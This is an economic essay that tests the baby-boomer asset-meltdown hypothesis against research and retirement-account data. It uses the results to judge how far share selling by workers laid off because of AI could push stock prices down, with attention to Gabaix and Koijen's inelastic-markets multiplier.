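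In 1998, Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, wrote that the question "Sell? Sell to whom?" might haunt the baby boomers (quoted in Poterba 2001, *Demographic Structure and Asset Returns*). He later said that boomers might see their shares, bonds and homes lose up to half their value over the rest of their lives, according to the economist Robin Brooks in *Demographic Change and Asset Prices*.

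The Los Angeles Times also gave reasons for doubt. The youngest boomers would be only 47 in 2011 and still buying. Many older ones would have to keep working, and those who retired would need shares to protect them from inflation for another twenty years. The newspaper cited a 1993 study by Sylvester Schieber and John Shoven, who expected that from 2006 private pension funds would pay out more than they received in contributions. The funds could cover the difference with dividends and interest until at least 2020 without selling assets. But dividends paid to retirees could not be used to buy more shares, so the funds would buy less even before they started selling.

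### Two generations and a fixed number of shares

Poterba sets out the reasoning behind the fear in a simple model. People work when they are young and save a fraction s of their wage, w. When they are old, they sell everything they own to the next generation of workers. There are K shares, a number that never changes, and the N workers put all their savings into them. The price, P, has to make the value of the shares equal to the workers' savings:

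P × K = N × s × w

Suppose 100 million workers each earn $3 million over their careers and save 10% of it. Together they have $30 trillion to spend on shares. If there are 300 billion shares, each costs $100. If the next generation has 20% fewer workers, or 80 million, they have $24 trillion to spend, and the price also falls by 20%, to $80. The large generation has then bought at $100 and sold at $80.

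A displaced worker who never finds another job drops out of N. In the earlier illustration of Carson Block's forecast, AI displaces 9 million of the roughly 165 million people with jobs. If they had saved twice as much as the average worker, total savings would fall by about 11%, and so would the share price. That figure assumes they sell everything, since only people with wages own shares at the end of the model. The Norwegian and American records suggest they would sell much less. The model also leaves out rich households that buy shares with dividends and business profits.

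### When companies can build more capital

The K in the model stands for the capital that companies own, such as buildings and machines. If the amount of capital is fixed, extra savings can only raise its price. But companies can respond to high share prices by issuing new shares and spending the money on new capital, so prices rise less in the boom and fall less afterwards. Poterba describes a simulation by the economist Peter Yoo in which a baby boom raises asset prices by about 35% if the amount of capital is fixed, but by only 15% if companies can produce more. Prices peak about 35 years after the baby boom begins.

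*Demography and the Long-Run Predictability of the Stock Market* (Geanakoplos, Magill and Quinzii, 2004) found much larger effects. People in its model save little when young, save heavily in middle age and sell in retirement. Large generations of 79 million alternate with small ones of 52 million, matching the numbers of Americans born in 1945–64 and 1925–44. With a fixed amount of capital, the valuation multiple is 19.4 when the large generation is middle-aged and 8.4 when the small generation is middle-aged, though total output differs by only 7% between the two periods.

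The table shows how much the total value of companies falls when the small generation replaces the large one in middle age. The percentages come from the prices that Geanakoplos and colleagues report.

| Cost of changing the amount of capital | Fall in companies' total value |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Low | 45% |
| High | 53% |
| Amount cannot change | 57% |

In the first row, the price of each machine stays the same. Companies are worth less because they own fewer machines, having paid shareholders higher dividends instead of replacing the machines that wore out. The price of existing capital falls only when changing the amount of capital is costly.

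These falls are larger than the boomers' retirement would cause, because the generation after the boomers was not as small as the one in the model. When Geanakoplos and colleagues set the smaller generation at 69 million, the number of Americans born in 1965–84, the fall with fixed capital shrank from 57% to 25%. They predicted that the American valuation multiple would decline over the twenty years after 2004. In a version of the model with shorter time periods, prices peak when the number of people aged 40 to 59 is highest relative to the number aged 20 to 39, so they start to fall while many of the large generation are still working.

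*What Will Happen to Financial Markets When the Baby Boomers Retire?* (Brooks, 2000) models an economy in which companies can turn savings into capital at no extra cost, so the price of capital hardly matters and boomers lose through lower returns. While boomers are working, many workers share the existing machines, so each machine earns more. When they retire, there are too many machines for the remaining workers, and each machine earns less. Boomers approaching retirement also crowd into safe bonds, which lowers the interest on them. According to Poterba, the safe return in Brooks's simulation rises from 4.5% a year to 4.8% when the boomers are saving most, then falls to just over 4.1% when they retire. Someone who invested for 20 years at 4.1% instead of 4.5% would end up with about 7% less. Cai (2004), in *Baby Boom, Asset Market Meltdown and Liquidity Trap*, reports that the return on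 capital moves even less, from a peak of 4.64% to a low of 4.45%.

In *The Baby Boom and the Stock Market Boom*, Lim and Weil (2003) used actual population forecasts and took the cost of installing new capital from earlier research. Even with the highest cost they considered, and households that strongly dislike changes in their spending, share prices in their model fell by only about 16.5% over the two decades after a peak around 2012. Lim and Weil thought this far too small to call a meltdown. The value of capital itself fell by about 10%. Shares fell further because companies had $65 of debt for every $100 of shares, and the debt did not shrink. If a company with $165 of capital loses a tenth of it, the whole $16.50 loss comes out of the $100 of shares.

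Companies would have much less time to adjust to layoffs than to baby boomers' retirement. Lim and Weil assume that 4.1% of capital wears out each year, so companies that stopped investing would still have 88% of their capital after three years. If people sold shares as quickly as Block expects, the versions of these models in which capital is fixed or costly to change would be the better guide.

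### The dispute between Poterba and Abel

In the simple model, retirees sell everything. Poterba found from surveys that retirees actually run down their savings slowly, perhaps in case they live longer than expected or because they want to leave money to their children. He combined this pattern with population forecasts and projected that total demand for assets would not fall when the boomers retired, so he rejected the asset meltdown hypothesis.

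Andrew Abel of the Wharton School accepted that retirees would keep much of their wealth but still predicted that prices would fall. In *Will Bequests Attenuate the Predicted Meltdown in Stock Prices When Baby Boomers Retire?* (2001), he argued that Poterba had considered the demand for capital but ignored its supply.

Abel's reasoning can be illustrated with two countries that differ only in how much people want to leave to their children. In the country where people want to leave more, they always save more and hold more capital. Because they have done so for generations, companies there have also built more capital. When a small generation starts working, it has more savings per person than in the other country, but also more capital to buy. These differences cancel, so the price of capital falls by the same percentage in both countries.

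A little algebra shows why. Measure the price so that P = 1 leaves the amount of capital unchanged, and let λ be how strongly companies respond to a higher price. If the older generation holds K₀ of capital, the amount available to the younger one is:

K₁ = K₀ × P₁^λ

Each generation's savings equal the value of the capital it buys, so P₀K₀ = N₀sw and P₁K₁ = N₁sw. Putting these together gives:

P₁^(1+λ) = P₀ × N₁/N₀

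The saving rate, s, cancels out. A stronger wish to leave bequests raises s for both generations, so it doesn't affect how the price changes between them.

Suppose λ is 1 and the price starts at its normal level. A generation 20% larger than the one before raises the price by about 10%. If the next generation is 20% smaller than the large one, the price falls by about 15%. Even if the next generation is just as large, the price falls by about 4%, because companies built extra capital during the boom.

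This result depends on every generation having the same wish to leave bequests, and on companies having had time to adjust. Abel chose equations that make the cancellation exact, to show that demand alone cannot predict prices. In the fixed-capital version of the model by Geanakoplos and colleagues, bequests reduce the fall in prices from 57% to 44%, partly because people in the small generation each inherit more. Social Security and the cost of raising children each increase the fall to about 65% when added alone. With all three included, prices fall by 56%, almost as much as in the basic model.

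In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Abel said too much was uncertain for a precise forecast. Immigration, higher birth rates and later retirement could all reduce the effect of the boomers' selling. Santoro took a position between the two economists in a Congressional Budget Office paper, *Will the Demand for Assets Fall When the Baby Boomers Retire?* Santoro did not expect a large drop in demand but noted that several studies predicted a temporary fall in prices, because demand would shrink faster than the amount of capital.

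Poterba's argument is stronger for displaced workers than for retirees. Retirees' habit of spending their savings slowly is lasting, so it affects share prices both before and after the boomers retire. If AI layoffs come as a surprise, the price beforehand does not depend on how many shares displaced workers will later sell, so the price falls less if they sell fewer.

### Foreign buyers and higher wages

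Retirees could also sell to people abroad. Siegel came to hope that savers in China and India would buy the boomers' assets. Geanakoplos and colleagues agreed that only investors from developing countries could realistically make up for the shortage of younger American buyers, since most other rich countries were aging too. When they wrote, foreigners owned less than 11% of American shares. Cai was less hopeful, because countries had tended to invest their savings at home. AI layoffs could also leave too few foreign buyers if they reached other rich countries at about the same time.

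Cai also argues that the next generation of workers might earn enough to buy the boomers' assets at the old price. The boomers' savings pay for more capital, which makes workers more productive and raises their wages. In the two-generation formula, a 25% rise in w would fully offset a 20% fall in N. Cai finds that the wage effect is strongest when capital is scarce, so a boom in asset prices need not end in a meltdown. AI could reverse this effect if new capital replaced workers and lowered their wages.

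Brooks considers the simulated effects of the boomers' retirement to be upper bounds. Most of the models leave out foreign investors, assume that retirees spend all their savings, and treat everyone of the same age as equally rich.

### Selling that investors see coming

The boomers' retirement was predictable. Poterba points out that investors could have known at least two decades in advance how many Americans would be in their main saving years in the 1990s. They had reason to buy shares before the boomers did, which would have raised prices early. Likewise, investors who expect a wave of selling have reason to sell before it starts.

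The $100 share from the earlier example will pay $2 next year, its payouts grow by 5% a year, and investors require a 7% return. If they learn that many people will have to sell in ten years, and that the remaining buyers will then require 7.5%, they will expect the share to be 20% cheaper at that point than it would otherwise have been. Nobody who expects that drop will pay the full price the day before it, or the day before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so the price falls as soon as investors learn about the future sales.

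The price today is the present value of ten years of dividends, about $17, plus the present value of the share in ten years' time, about $83. The expected selling cuts the second part by a fifth, so the price falls at once from $100 to about $83, and there is no crash when the selling begins. After the initial fall, the price grows by about 4.6% a year instead of 5%, but holders still earn 7% because the dividends are larger relative to the lower price.

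| When investors learn of the selling | Immediate fall in the share price |
|---|---|
| 20 years before | 14% |
| 10 years before | 17% |
| 1 year before | 20% |
| When it begins | 20% |

This calculation assumes that investors can put their money elsewhere if shares don't offer 7%. But they can't all sell early, because someone has to own every share until the selling starts. In several of the baby boom models, people have no other way to save for retirement. They keep buying shares they know will fall in price because they need some money in old age.

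Foresight can make the fall larger. If people in the model by Geanakoplos and colleagues ignore the future and save a fixed amount in middle age, prices fall by about a third when the small generation replaces the large one. If they look ahead, the large generation expects to sell at low prices and saves more to compensate, while the small generation expects to sell at high prices and saves less. Prices then rise further in the boom and fall by 57% afterwards. Lim and Weil also found that prices would fall by almost the same percentage between 2010 and 2030 whether people learned about the aging population in 1970, 1980 or 1990.

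In Cai's model, savers can hold cash, which keeps its value when share prices fall. This can help them avoid a severe meltdown, but if many of them choose cash, the economy may end up in a liquidity trap, in which interest rates cannot fall far enough to get people to invest.

Investors cannot predict AI layoffs as reliably as they could predict when boomers would reach retirement age. Block and his critics disagree about whether the layoffs will happen, so today's prices probably reflect only part of the possible damage. If investors think there is a one-in-four chance of layoffs that would lower a $100 share to $80, they will pay about $95 now. If they then become convinced that the layoffs are coming, the price could drop to $80 within days.

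Most of the displaced workers would not yet have sold any shares. Once the claims manager ran out of cash, she would sell at about $80 to buyers who already expected her to sell. The price would fall further only if she and others sold more than those buyers had expected.

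## What happened to share prices as the baby boomers retired

The oldest baby boomers reached 62, the earliest age for Social Security retirement benefits, in 2008, and the youngest reached it in 2026. The S&P 500 rose from 1,468 at the end of 2007 to about 7,302 on December 4, 2026, roughly tripling after inflation.

Share prices rose as the baby boomers retired, despite predictions of a meltdown. That could be because selling has little effect on prices or because the boomers didn't sell. Most of the evidence points to the second explanation, so the rise is less informative about the effect of AI layoffs than it might seem.

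### Poterba's evidence

Poterba's 2001 study measured how much people own at each age, using the Federal Reserve's surveys of family finances. In any single survey, average wealth is highest for households in their early 60s, and older households own clearly less. Those older households also earned less during their careers, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that retirees spend their savings.

Poterba tracked people born in the same years from one survey to the next and found that their wealth declined much less in old age than a single survey implies. A single survey can mislead because it compares people born in different years. For example, the average 65-year-old in a survey might have $200,000 and the average 80-year-old $150,000. If the 80-year-old had $155,000 when she was 65, she has spent $5,000 in 15 years, not $50,000.

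He combined these averages with population forecasts to project the total demand for assets:

A(t) = Σ N(a, t) × w(a)

Here N(a, t) is the number of people aged a in year t, w(a) is the average amount people of that age own, and the sum covers all adult ages. If the average holdings of 20 million people fall from $200,000 to $190,000 as they age, demand falls from $4 trillion to $3.8 trillion. If their average holdings fell to $100,000, demand would halve. Because Poterba's averages fell so little after retirement, he projected no sharp drop in demand between 2020 and 2050.

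The projection assumes boomers would behave like earlier retirees, but more of those retirees had company pensions that paid them for life, so they had less need to spend their own savings.

Poterba also compared the proportion of people in their prime saving years, 40 to 64, with past returns on shares, government bonds and Treasury bills in the United States, Canada and Britain, and found no reliable relationship. His measure of asset demand tended to be high when share prices were high relative to dividends, but he didn't expect demand to fall, so this gave no reason to expect a crash.

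Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists, because a country's age structure changes so slowly. Seventy years of American data include only one baby boom. The proportion of people in their prime saving years rose for two decades as boomers reached middle age, but so did many other things that might have raised share prices. More years of data from the same boom hardly help to tell these explanations apart. For the same reason, a close match between age structure and share prices would be weak evidence that one affects the other.

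### What the GAO and the CBO expected

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates policy questions for Congress, concluded in *Baby Boom Generation* (2006) that the retirement of 78 million boomers was unlikely to cause a stock market crash, mainly because most boomers had little to sell. The wealthiest tenth of boomers owned about two thirds of the generation's financial assets, not counting traditional pensions, and could probably live on the income from them. About a third of boomers had no stocks, bonds, mutual funds or retirement accounts.

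Suppose the richest tenth of boomers sold nothing, and each of the others sold all their assets in equal amounts over the 20 years after retiring. The other nine-tenths owned a third of the generation's assets, so they would never sell more than about 1.7% of the generation's assets in a year.

GAO also found that most retirees at the time were spending their savings slowly and that many were still adding to them. It expected boomers to do the same, and their retirements to be spread out, since the oldest boomers are 19 years older than the youngest. In its own statistical analysis of stock returns from 1948 to 2004, GAO found that dividends, industrial production and other economic and financial factors explained more of the variation than changes in the population's age structure did.

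The Congressional Budget Office reached a similar conclusion a few years later. Santoro, writing for the office, noted that the richest 1% of Americans held a third of the country's financial assets, and that they rarely spend much of their wealth in retirement and usually leave bequests. Population trends and asset prices had shown little connection in the past. The financial crisis might lead some boomers to retire later, but a delay of a year or two would not change total demand for assets much.

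### The San Francisco Fed's forecast

Liu and Spiegel (2011), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, were more pessimistic. In *Boomer Retirement*, they compared the valuation multiple of the S&P 500 with the ratio of Americans aged 40 to 49 to those aged 60 to 69. From 1981 to 2000, as boomers entered their 40s, the age ratio rose from 1.2 to about 2.1 and the multiple tripled from about 8 to 24. Both then fell. Between 1954 and 2010, the age ratio accounted for about 61% of the movement in the multiple.

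Everyone who would be in their 40s or 60s over the next two decades had already been born, so Liu and Spiegel could use official population projections to forecast the multiple. They estimated that when the multiple differed from the level implied by the age ratio, 43% of the gap closed within a year. They predicted that the multiple would fall to 8.3 in 2025 and then recover slightly.

The forecast was accurate for about a year. The 2011 and 2016 figures below come from the San Francisco Fed's *Is Boomer Retirement Still Weighing Down U.S. Equity Markets?*, in which Liu and Spiegel ran their original model with the actual age ratios.

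| Year | Valuation multiple predicted from age structure | Actual multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 15 (starting point) | about 15 |
| 2011 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| 2016 | 9.1 | 20.6 |
| 2025 | 8.3 | 20 or more |

The last figure is FactSet's average for the five years to August 2026 and is based on expected earnings. Liu and Spiegel used past earnings, which are lower when profits are growing, so the multiple would be higher than 20 by their measure.

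The forecast for share prices was just as far off. Real share prices roughly tripled between 2010 and 2021, whereas Liu and Spiegel had calculated that they would fall by 13%. Their calculation assumed that profits would grow by 3.42% a year after inflation, as they had since 1954.

Looking back, Liu and Spiegel accepted that the historical relationship might have been a coincidence. They didn't rule out that the multiple would fall back to the predicted level, as it had after rising far above it in the 1990s. But the current gap has lasted much longer than their model implies. In the model, 43% of any gap closes each year, so a multiple more than twice the predicted level should have been close to it again within about five years.

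Because the United States has had only one baby boom, evidence from other countries is useful. In *Global Aging*, Liu, Spiegel and Wang (2014) looked for the same relationship in other industrial countries and did not find it. Their result, published three years after the forecast, strongly suggested that the American pattern was a coincidence or depended on something particular to the United States.

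### Studies that found an effect

Most researchers expected retiring boomers to lower share prices somewhat. *Future Equity Patterns and Baby Boomer Retirements* (Andrews, Oberoi and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 61 papers on the question for the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance and pension risks.

| Conclusion | Papers |
|---|---|
| Severe fall in asset values | 4 |
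| Moderate fall | 33 |
| No meltdown | 14 |
| Inconclusive | 3 |
| Only slightly relevant | 7 |

Some of the 14 papers that reject a meltdown still predict a moderate fall in share prices, and one argues that the boomers' retirement might raise them.

The evidence for a moderate fall is weaker than the number of papers suggests. Many of the papers are theoretical and work out what would happen if retirees sold shares. Those that use data often rely on the same few decades of American history, so they cannot confirm one another as independent experiments would. For example, Bakshi and Chen, whom Liu and Spiegel cite, linked the long rise in asset prices in the 1980s and 1990s to boomers reaching middle age, and Geanakoplos and colleagues linked prices to the ratio of middle-aged to young adults. Both studies depend heavily on the period when boomers were in their 30s and 40s.

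Andrews and colleagues closely examined two of the more pessimistic papers. They warned that Liu and Spiegel could have found a false relationship because their paper left out other influences on share prices, including expected inflation, expected growth and the amount of money in the financial system. The other paper, by Abel, sets out a theory which implies that the valuation multiple should be high when companies invest heavily. Investment and the multiple did tend to rise together in American data from 1961 to 2012, but after Andrews and colleagues allowed for the previous year's multiple, the remaining link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

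In *Revisiting the asset-meltdown hypothesis*, a review for the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), Schich (2009) found some support for a link between population and asset prices but thought the link might not be strong. Schich added that a major uncertainty was how far prices already reflected the coming retirements.

### Why retirees sell slowly

Retirees keep a reserve because they don't know when they will die or what their medical care will cost. De Nardi, French and colleagues (2021) report in *Why Do People Save During Retirement?* that retired single people use up their savings very slowly, while retired couples tend to get richer as they age. They attribute this mainly to the risk of large medical bills near the end of life and the wish to leave money to surviving family members.

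Saving for nursing care and saving to leave money to children reinforce each other, because the same money can serve both purposes. A couple that saves $300,000 for nursing care can leave it to their children if neither partner needs the care. This overlap makes it hard to tell why a household is saving.

In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) built a model to separate saving for medical expenses from saving for bequests. Retirees in the model face uncertain lifespans and medical costs, and couples can leave money when each partner dies. By their estimate, medical costs are the stronger reason to save in the majority of households. Leaving money to heirs matters more to couples and the rich, who hold most of the wealth.

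This matters for share prices because the people with the most shares have the least need to sell them. A retiree with $100,000 may eventually spend all of it on care, but one with $10 million probably won't.

Retirees do much of their selling near the end of life. De Nardi, French and Jones (2015), in *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement*, found that a couple's wealth drops sharply when one partner dies, and that the drops at the two deaths account for most of the decline in their wealth. High medical costs at the time of death explain a large part of these drops. The oldest boomers turned 80 in 2026, so many of these sales are still to come. But they will be spread over decades, and heirs may keep the shares they inherit.

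Recent records of individual retirement accounts (IRAs), which people open outside a workplace plan, show the same caution. *The IRA Investor Profile* (Schrass, Holden and Bogdan, 2026) covers 6.6 million owners of traditional IRAs. US law requires most owners to withdraw a minimum amount each year from age 73. Among owners aged 73 or older who withdrew money in 2023, 52.5% took exactly the standard minimum and 35.6% took more.

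The minimum withdrawal starts low, at about 3.8% of the balance at age 73 (the balance divided by 26.5), or about $19,000 from a $500,000 account. If the owner's investments earn 7% a year and she always takes only the minimum, her account keeps growing until she is in her late 80s. She doesn't have to spend the withdrawal either, and can pay the tax on it and use the rest to buy shares in an ordinary account.

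Congress suspended the required minimum withdrawals from retirement accounts in 2009, after share prices had collapsed, and again in 2020. The proportion of IRA owners who made a withdrawal fell from about 18% in 2008 to 13.9% in 2009, and from 25.1% in 2019 to 20.3% in 2020. Evidently many retirees had been withdrawing money only because the law required it.

They have also kept most of their savings in shares. Schrass and colleagues report that shares made up 73.6% of the money in traditional IRAs at the end of 2023, up from 64.0% ten years earlier, and the percentage rose in every age group. Part of the increase came from rising share prices, but owners who wanted to keep their old mix could have sold shares and bought bonds. This helps explain why Americans aged 70 and over now own almost twice their usual proportion of the country's stocks.

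### 401(k) plans that paid out more than they took in

According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Private Pension Plan Bulletin Historical Tables and Graphs*, withdrawals from 401(k) plans first overtook contributions in 2000, and the balance has changed direction several times since. *Something very significant just happened to 401(k) plans* (Tuttle, 2015) described the change as a recent "tipping point", and Michael Green dates it to late 2018.

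The table shows the years since 2013. The figures for 2023 come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Private Pension Plan Bulletin* (2026), and the last column uses the index's year-end closing level.

| Year | Paid in (billions) | Paid out (billions) | Net flow (billions) | Change in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $328 | $329 | −$1 | +30% |
| 2014 | $349 | $366 | −$16 | +11% |
| 2015 | $378 | $386 | −$8 | −1% |
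| 2016 | $399 | $392 | +$7 | +10% |
| 2017 | $429 | $425 | +$4 | +19% |
| 2018 | $465 | $474 | −$9 | −6% |
| 2019 | $500 | $519 | −$20 | +29% |
| 2020 | $517 | $615 | −$98 | +16% |
| 2021 | $583 | $680 | −$98 | +27% |
| 2022 | $633 | $617 | +$16 | −19% |
| 2023 | $678 | $685 | −$7 | +24% |

Over these 11 years, 401(k) plans paid out about $229 billion more than they took in. Their assets still more than doubled, from $3.5 trillion to $7.9 trillion, entirely because of investment returns.

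The years with the largest outflows were good years for shares, and the year with the largest inflow was the worst. As Green argues, rising prices tend to turn the net flow negative because withdrawals grow with balances, so this pattern doesn't mean that withdrawals raise prices. But net outflows of this size did not stop prices from rising.

Most of the money that left 401(k) plans was probably never spent. Workers who change jobs or retire often move their savings from a 401(k) to an IRA, which is called a rollover. The Department of Labor counts this as a payout, although the money usually goes back into shares within days. In 2022, households moved $670 billion from employers' plans to traditional IRAs, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Rollovers Fuel Multi-Trillion IRA Market* (2026), while 401(k) plans paid out $617 billion. In 2020, these rollovers totaled $594.8 billion,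 according to PLANADVISER's *Traditional IRAs the Destination for Rollover Dollars*, and 401(k) payouts totaled $615 billion.

Rollovers can exceed 401(k) payouts because some come from government plans and traditional pensions, so these figures don't show exactly how much 401(k) money moved to IRAs. More than $650 billion a year left 401(k)s and similar plans between 2020 and 2024, and most of it went to IRAs, according to analysts at the investment research company Morningstar, cited in PLANADVISER's *DC Assets Reach New Highs as Structural Hurdles Remain* (2026). Even if only 5% of the 401(k) payouts in the table had been rollovers, the remaining payouts would have been smaller than the contributions.

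That would still not prove that savers as a group were buying, because retirees also withdraw from their IRAs, and the 401(k) figures leave those withdrawals out. But comparing 401(k) contributions with payouts greatly overstates how much workers and retirees are selling.

Money has more clearly flowed out of traditional pension funds. In 2023, private pension funds of this type paid out $181.7 billion more than they received, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. For all private retirement plans, including 401(k)s, the gap was $197.8 billion. Schieber and Shoven had broadly foreseen such an outflow in 1993. The gap was only 1.6% of the plans' $12.4 trillion in assets, so they could have covered most or all of it with dividends and interest rather than by selling shares.

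### How much rising prices prove

Share prices depend on profits and interest rates as well as on who is selling. After-tax profits have more than doubled as a share of US output since 2000, so prices could have risen a lot even if selling by boomers held them back. If the valuation multiple had fallen from 20 to the 8.3 that Liu and Spiegel predicted, the S&P 500 would now be at about 3,000. That is still more than twice its level at the end of 2010, or about one and a half times after inflation.

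The multiple is therefore a better test than the price, because it removes the growth in profits that has already happened. It can still be high for other reasons, such as low interest rates. The yield on 10-year Treasury bonds fell from above 3% at the end of 2010 to below 1% in 2020, which may have offset some of the effect of the boomers' retirement. But the yield has since risen to about 5%, and investors were still paying 20 times expected earnings in August 2026. Hopes of rapid profit growth from AI probably explain part of the high multiple.

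Suppose the boomers did lower prices by as much as the models predicted, and the multiple was 20 anyway. Without their selling, it would have been higher:

| Predicted fall in prices | Multiple without the boomers' selling |
|---|---|
| 16.5% (Lim and Weil, highest estimate) | 24 |
| 25% (Geanakoplos and colleagues, fixed capital) | 27 |
| 45% (Liu and Spiegel, 2010–2025) | 36 |

At the peak of the internet boom in 2000, investors paid roughly 25 times expected earnings. It is hard to believe that they would have paid 36 times in 2026 if the boomers had been younger, but plausible that they would have paid 24 times. The evidence is therefore strong that the boomers' retirement did not cause a meltdown, but weak that it did not cause a modest fall.

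A few more decades of data would not settle the question. A 16.5% fall in prices spread over 20 years lowers returns by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Yearly returns on shares typically differ from their average by about 18 points, so even a 20-year average can easily be 4 points too high or too low by chance. Researchers would need about 1,600 years of returns to detect a 0.9-point reduction with the usual degree of confidence.

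The boomers' retirement may also have lowered prices before it began, because investors knew it was coming. In that case, the low prices around 2010 would already have reflected part of the effect, and the strong returns since then would be less surprising.

### How layoffs differ from retirement

The claims manager is 48. If she had kept her job until 65, she would have retired with a larger account, a smaller mortgage and a monthly check from Social Security. Most of these differences would lead her to sell more than a retiree does, but some would lead her to sell less.

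AI layoffs would be faster than the boomers' retirement and harder to foresee, which makes a sudden fall in prices more likely. The number of people involved would not be extraordinary. The earlier illustration of Block's forecast has 2.3 to 3 million workers displaced a year, while about 4.1 million Americans a year are turning 65 between 2024 and 2027, according to figures from the retirees' group AARP that PLANADVISER cites. But the layoffs would come on top of these retirements, and displaced workers who needed money quickly could sell much faster than retirees do.

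Many retirees can wait for prices to recover before selling, as they did when Congress suspended required minimum withdrawals from retirement accounts in 2009. Displaced workers with mortgages often have to sell sooner, so their sales are larger and more likely to come when prices are already low.

**Pensions and health insurance.** Social Security covers part of a retiree's living costs, and many boomers also have a company pension. The claims manager can't collect Social Security retirement benefits for another 14 years, and she normally can't join Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, for another 17. She may also lose her employer's health insurance. She therefore has to take more from her savings, but she also has a strong reason to spend less so that they last.

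The claims manager stops contributing to her account 17 years earlier than a worker who retires at 65 as planned. At $18,000 a year, she and her employer would have put in another $306,000, and losing those contributions lowers demand for shares. But she also has less to sell than a 65-year-old with the same career, because she hasn't made those contributions. In the IRA records that Schrass and colleagues studied, the proportion of owners with at least $100,000 was highest between the ages of 70 and 74.

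Unlike retirees over 59½, many displaced workers would owe a tax penalty on withdrawals from their retirement accounts. In 2023, 20.9% of IRA owners aged 60 to 72 took money out, compared with 5.3% of those under 60. Most of the younger group had jobs and needed the money less, so the penalty explains only part of the gap. It still discourages selling, especially by people who have other savings to use first.

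GAO pointed out in 2006 that the return on companies' equipment tends to fall when boomers retire. Replacing workers with AI would instead raise profits, as long as companies could still sell what they make. Higher profits would support share prices while displaced workers sold their shares.

Layoffs would also make the 401(k) figures harder to interpret. About 69% of the money rolled over into IRAs comes from people who have changed or lost jobs, according to Kiplinger's *Most of the Money in IRAs Comes from a Surprising Source*. A wave of layoffs would therefore raise 401(k) payouts even if the workers kept all their shares. Some rollovers do lead to sales, because former employers can automatically move small balances to an IRA, where the money may sit in cash, but these accounts are too small to affect the market much.

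In the last recession with mass layoffs, 401(k) contributions fell by $27 billion, or almost 10%, between 2008 and 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. Payouts fell by $25 billion, partly because falling share prices had shrunk balances. The plans therefore still took in about $50 billion more than they paid out in 2009, only slightly less than the year before. They no longer have a surplus of that size, since contributions and payouts were almost equal in 2023. If contributions fell by 10% from their 2023 level and payouts didn't fall at all, the plans would pay out about $75 billion a year more than they received. Their net outflows were larger than that in both 2020 and 2021, and share prices rose in both years.

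## How far a given amount of selling moves prices

According to textbook finance theory, displaced workers could sell hundreds of billions of dollars of shares and hardly affect the market. They sell because they need money, not because they know something bad about the companies, so other investors should readily buy from them at a tiny discount. Standard models imply a price multiplier between 0.05 and 0.1, meaning that selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 0.05% to 0.1%. Selling 10% of all American shares would therefore lower prices by 1% at most.

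In *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, Gabaix and Koijen (2021) estimate that if a fund sold bonds and slowly bought $1 billion of US shares, the total value of US shares would rise by about $5 billion. If the fund sold shares instead, the total would fall by the same amount. They call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. A market is inelastic when investors barely change how much they hold as prices change. Gabaix and Koijen also surveyed 192 Twitter users and 102 people at an online finance seminar about the $1 billion purchase, and the median answer in both groups was that it would not change the total value of US shares.

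### A fund that must keep 80% in shares

Their explanation is that many investors follow fixed rules. Suppose one fund owns all 80 shares in the market, worth $1 each, and $20 of bonds. It must keep 80% of its money in shares. Everyone else owns only bonds.

A saver now moves $1 of bonds into the fund. The fund has $21 of bonds, and its target is to hold four times as much in shares, or $84, but nobody else has any shares to sell. The price rises until the 80 shares are worth $84, or $1.05 each. Normally 80 cents of the saver's dollar would have gone into shares. The shares have gained $4 in value, which is $5 for each dollar that would have gone into them.

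Withdrawals have the same effect in reverse. If the claims manager takes out $1, the fund pays her from its bonds and has $19 in bonds left. It now has too much in shares and tries to sell 80 cents' worth, but finds no buyers. The price falls to 95 cents, where the 80 shares are worth $76, which is $4 less than before and again four times the value of the bonds.

If the fund must keep a fraction θ of its money in shares, the multiplier is 1/(1 − θ). That comes to 2.5 for a fund with 60% in shares and 10 for one with 90%. Real funds have some freedom to buy more shares when they look cheap, so Gabaix and Koijen add a term for this:

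M = 1/(1 − θ + κδ)

Here M is the price multiplier, δ is the dividend yield, and κ measures how strongly investors increase their shareholdings when expected returns rise. With their values of 87.5% for θ, 3.7% for δ and 1 for κ, M is 6.2. If investors were ten times as responsive (κ = 10), M would be 2. In the textbook view, κ is close to infinite and M is close to zero.

One reason investors don't respond more to a bargain is that the bargain is small. With a dividend yield of 3%, a 5% drop in prices caused only by selling raises the yearly return on shares by about 0.15 percentage points. Few investors would notice such a difference, and many have rules that would stop them from acting on it.

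### How Gabaix and Koijen measured it

Comparing flows with prices is not enough to find the multiplier, because good news leads people to buy shares and would raise prices even without their buying. To find trades unrelated to the news, Gabaix and Koijen developed a method called granular instrumental variables, which uses the decisions of investors large enough to move the market on their own.

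Suppose pension funds are one of five groups of investors and hold 40% of all shares. Good news makes every group want 1% more shares. Pension funds want another 2% for reasons of their own, such as a change in their rules. The average increase in demand, weighted by each group's holdings, is 1.8%. The simple average is only 1.4%, because it gives pension funds a weight of one fifth. The news adds 1% to both averages, so subtracting the second from the first removes its effect. The remaining 0.4 percentage points come only from the pension funds' own decision. If the market tends to rise by an extra 2% in quarters when this difference is 0.4 points larger, the multiplier is 5.

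Gabaix and Koijen applied the method to two sets of American data. They also list other economists' estimates for Chile and China.

| Evidence | Multiplier for the whole market |
|---|---|
| Shareholdings of broad investor groups, US, 1993–2018 | 5.3 to 7.1 |
| Mutual fund flows, US, 2000–2019 | 7.6 to 10.9 |
| Pension funds changing their mix of investments, Chile | 2.2 |
| Restrictions on new share listings, China | 2.6 to 6.5 |

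These figures are imprecise. The 5.3 has a standard error of 1.1, so the true value could easily be 3 or 7. The method also fails if the data still contain some influence that affects large investors more than small ones. The mutual fund estimate fell from 10.9 to 7.6 as Gabaix and Koijen removed more common influences, and removing others might lower it again. *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (van Binsbergen, David and Opp, 2026) reports that a 2023 version of Gabaix and Koijen's paper put the range of empirical estimates at 1.5 to 5.

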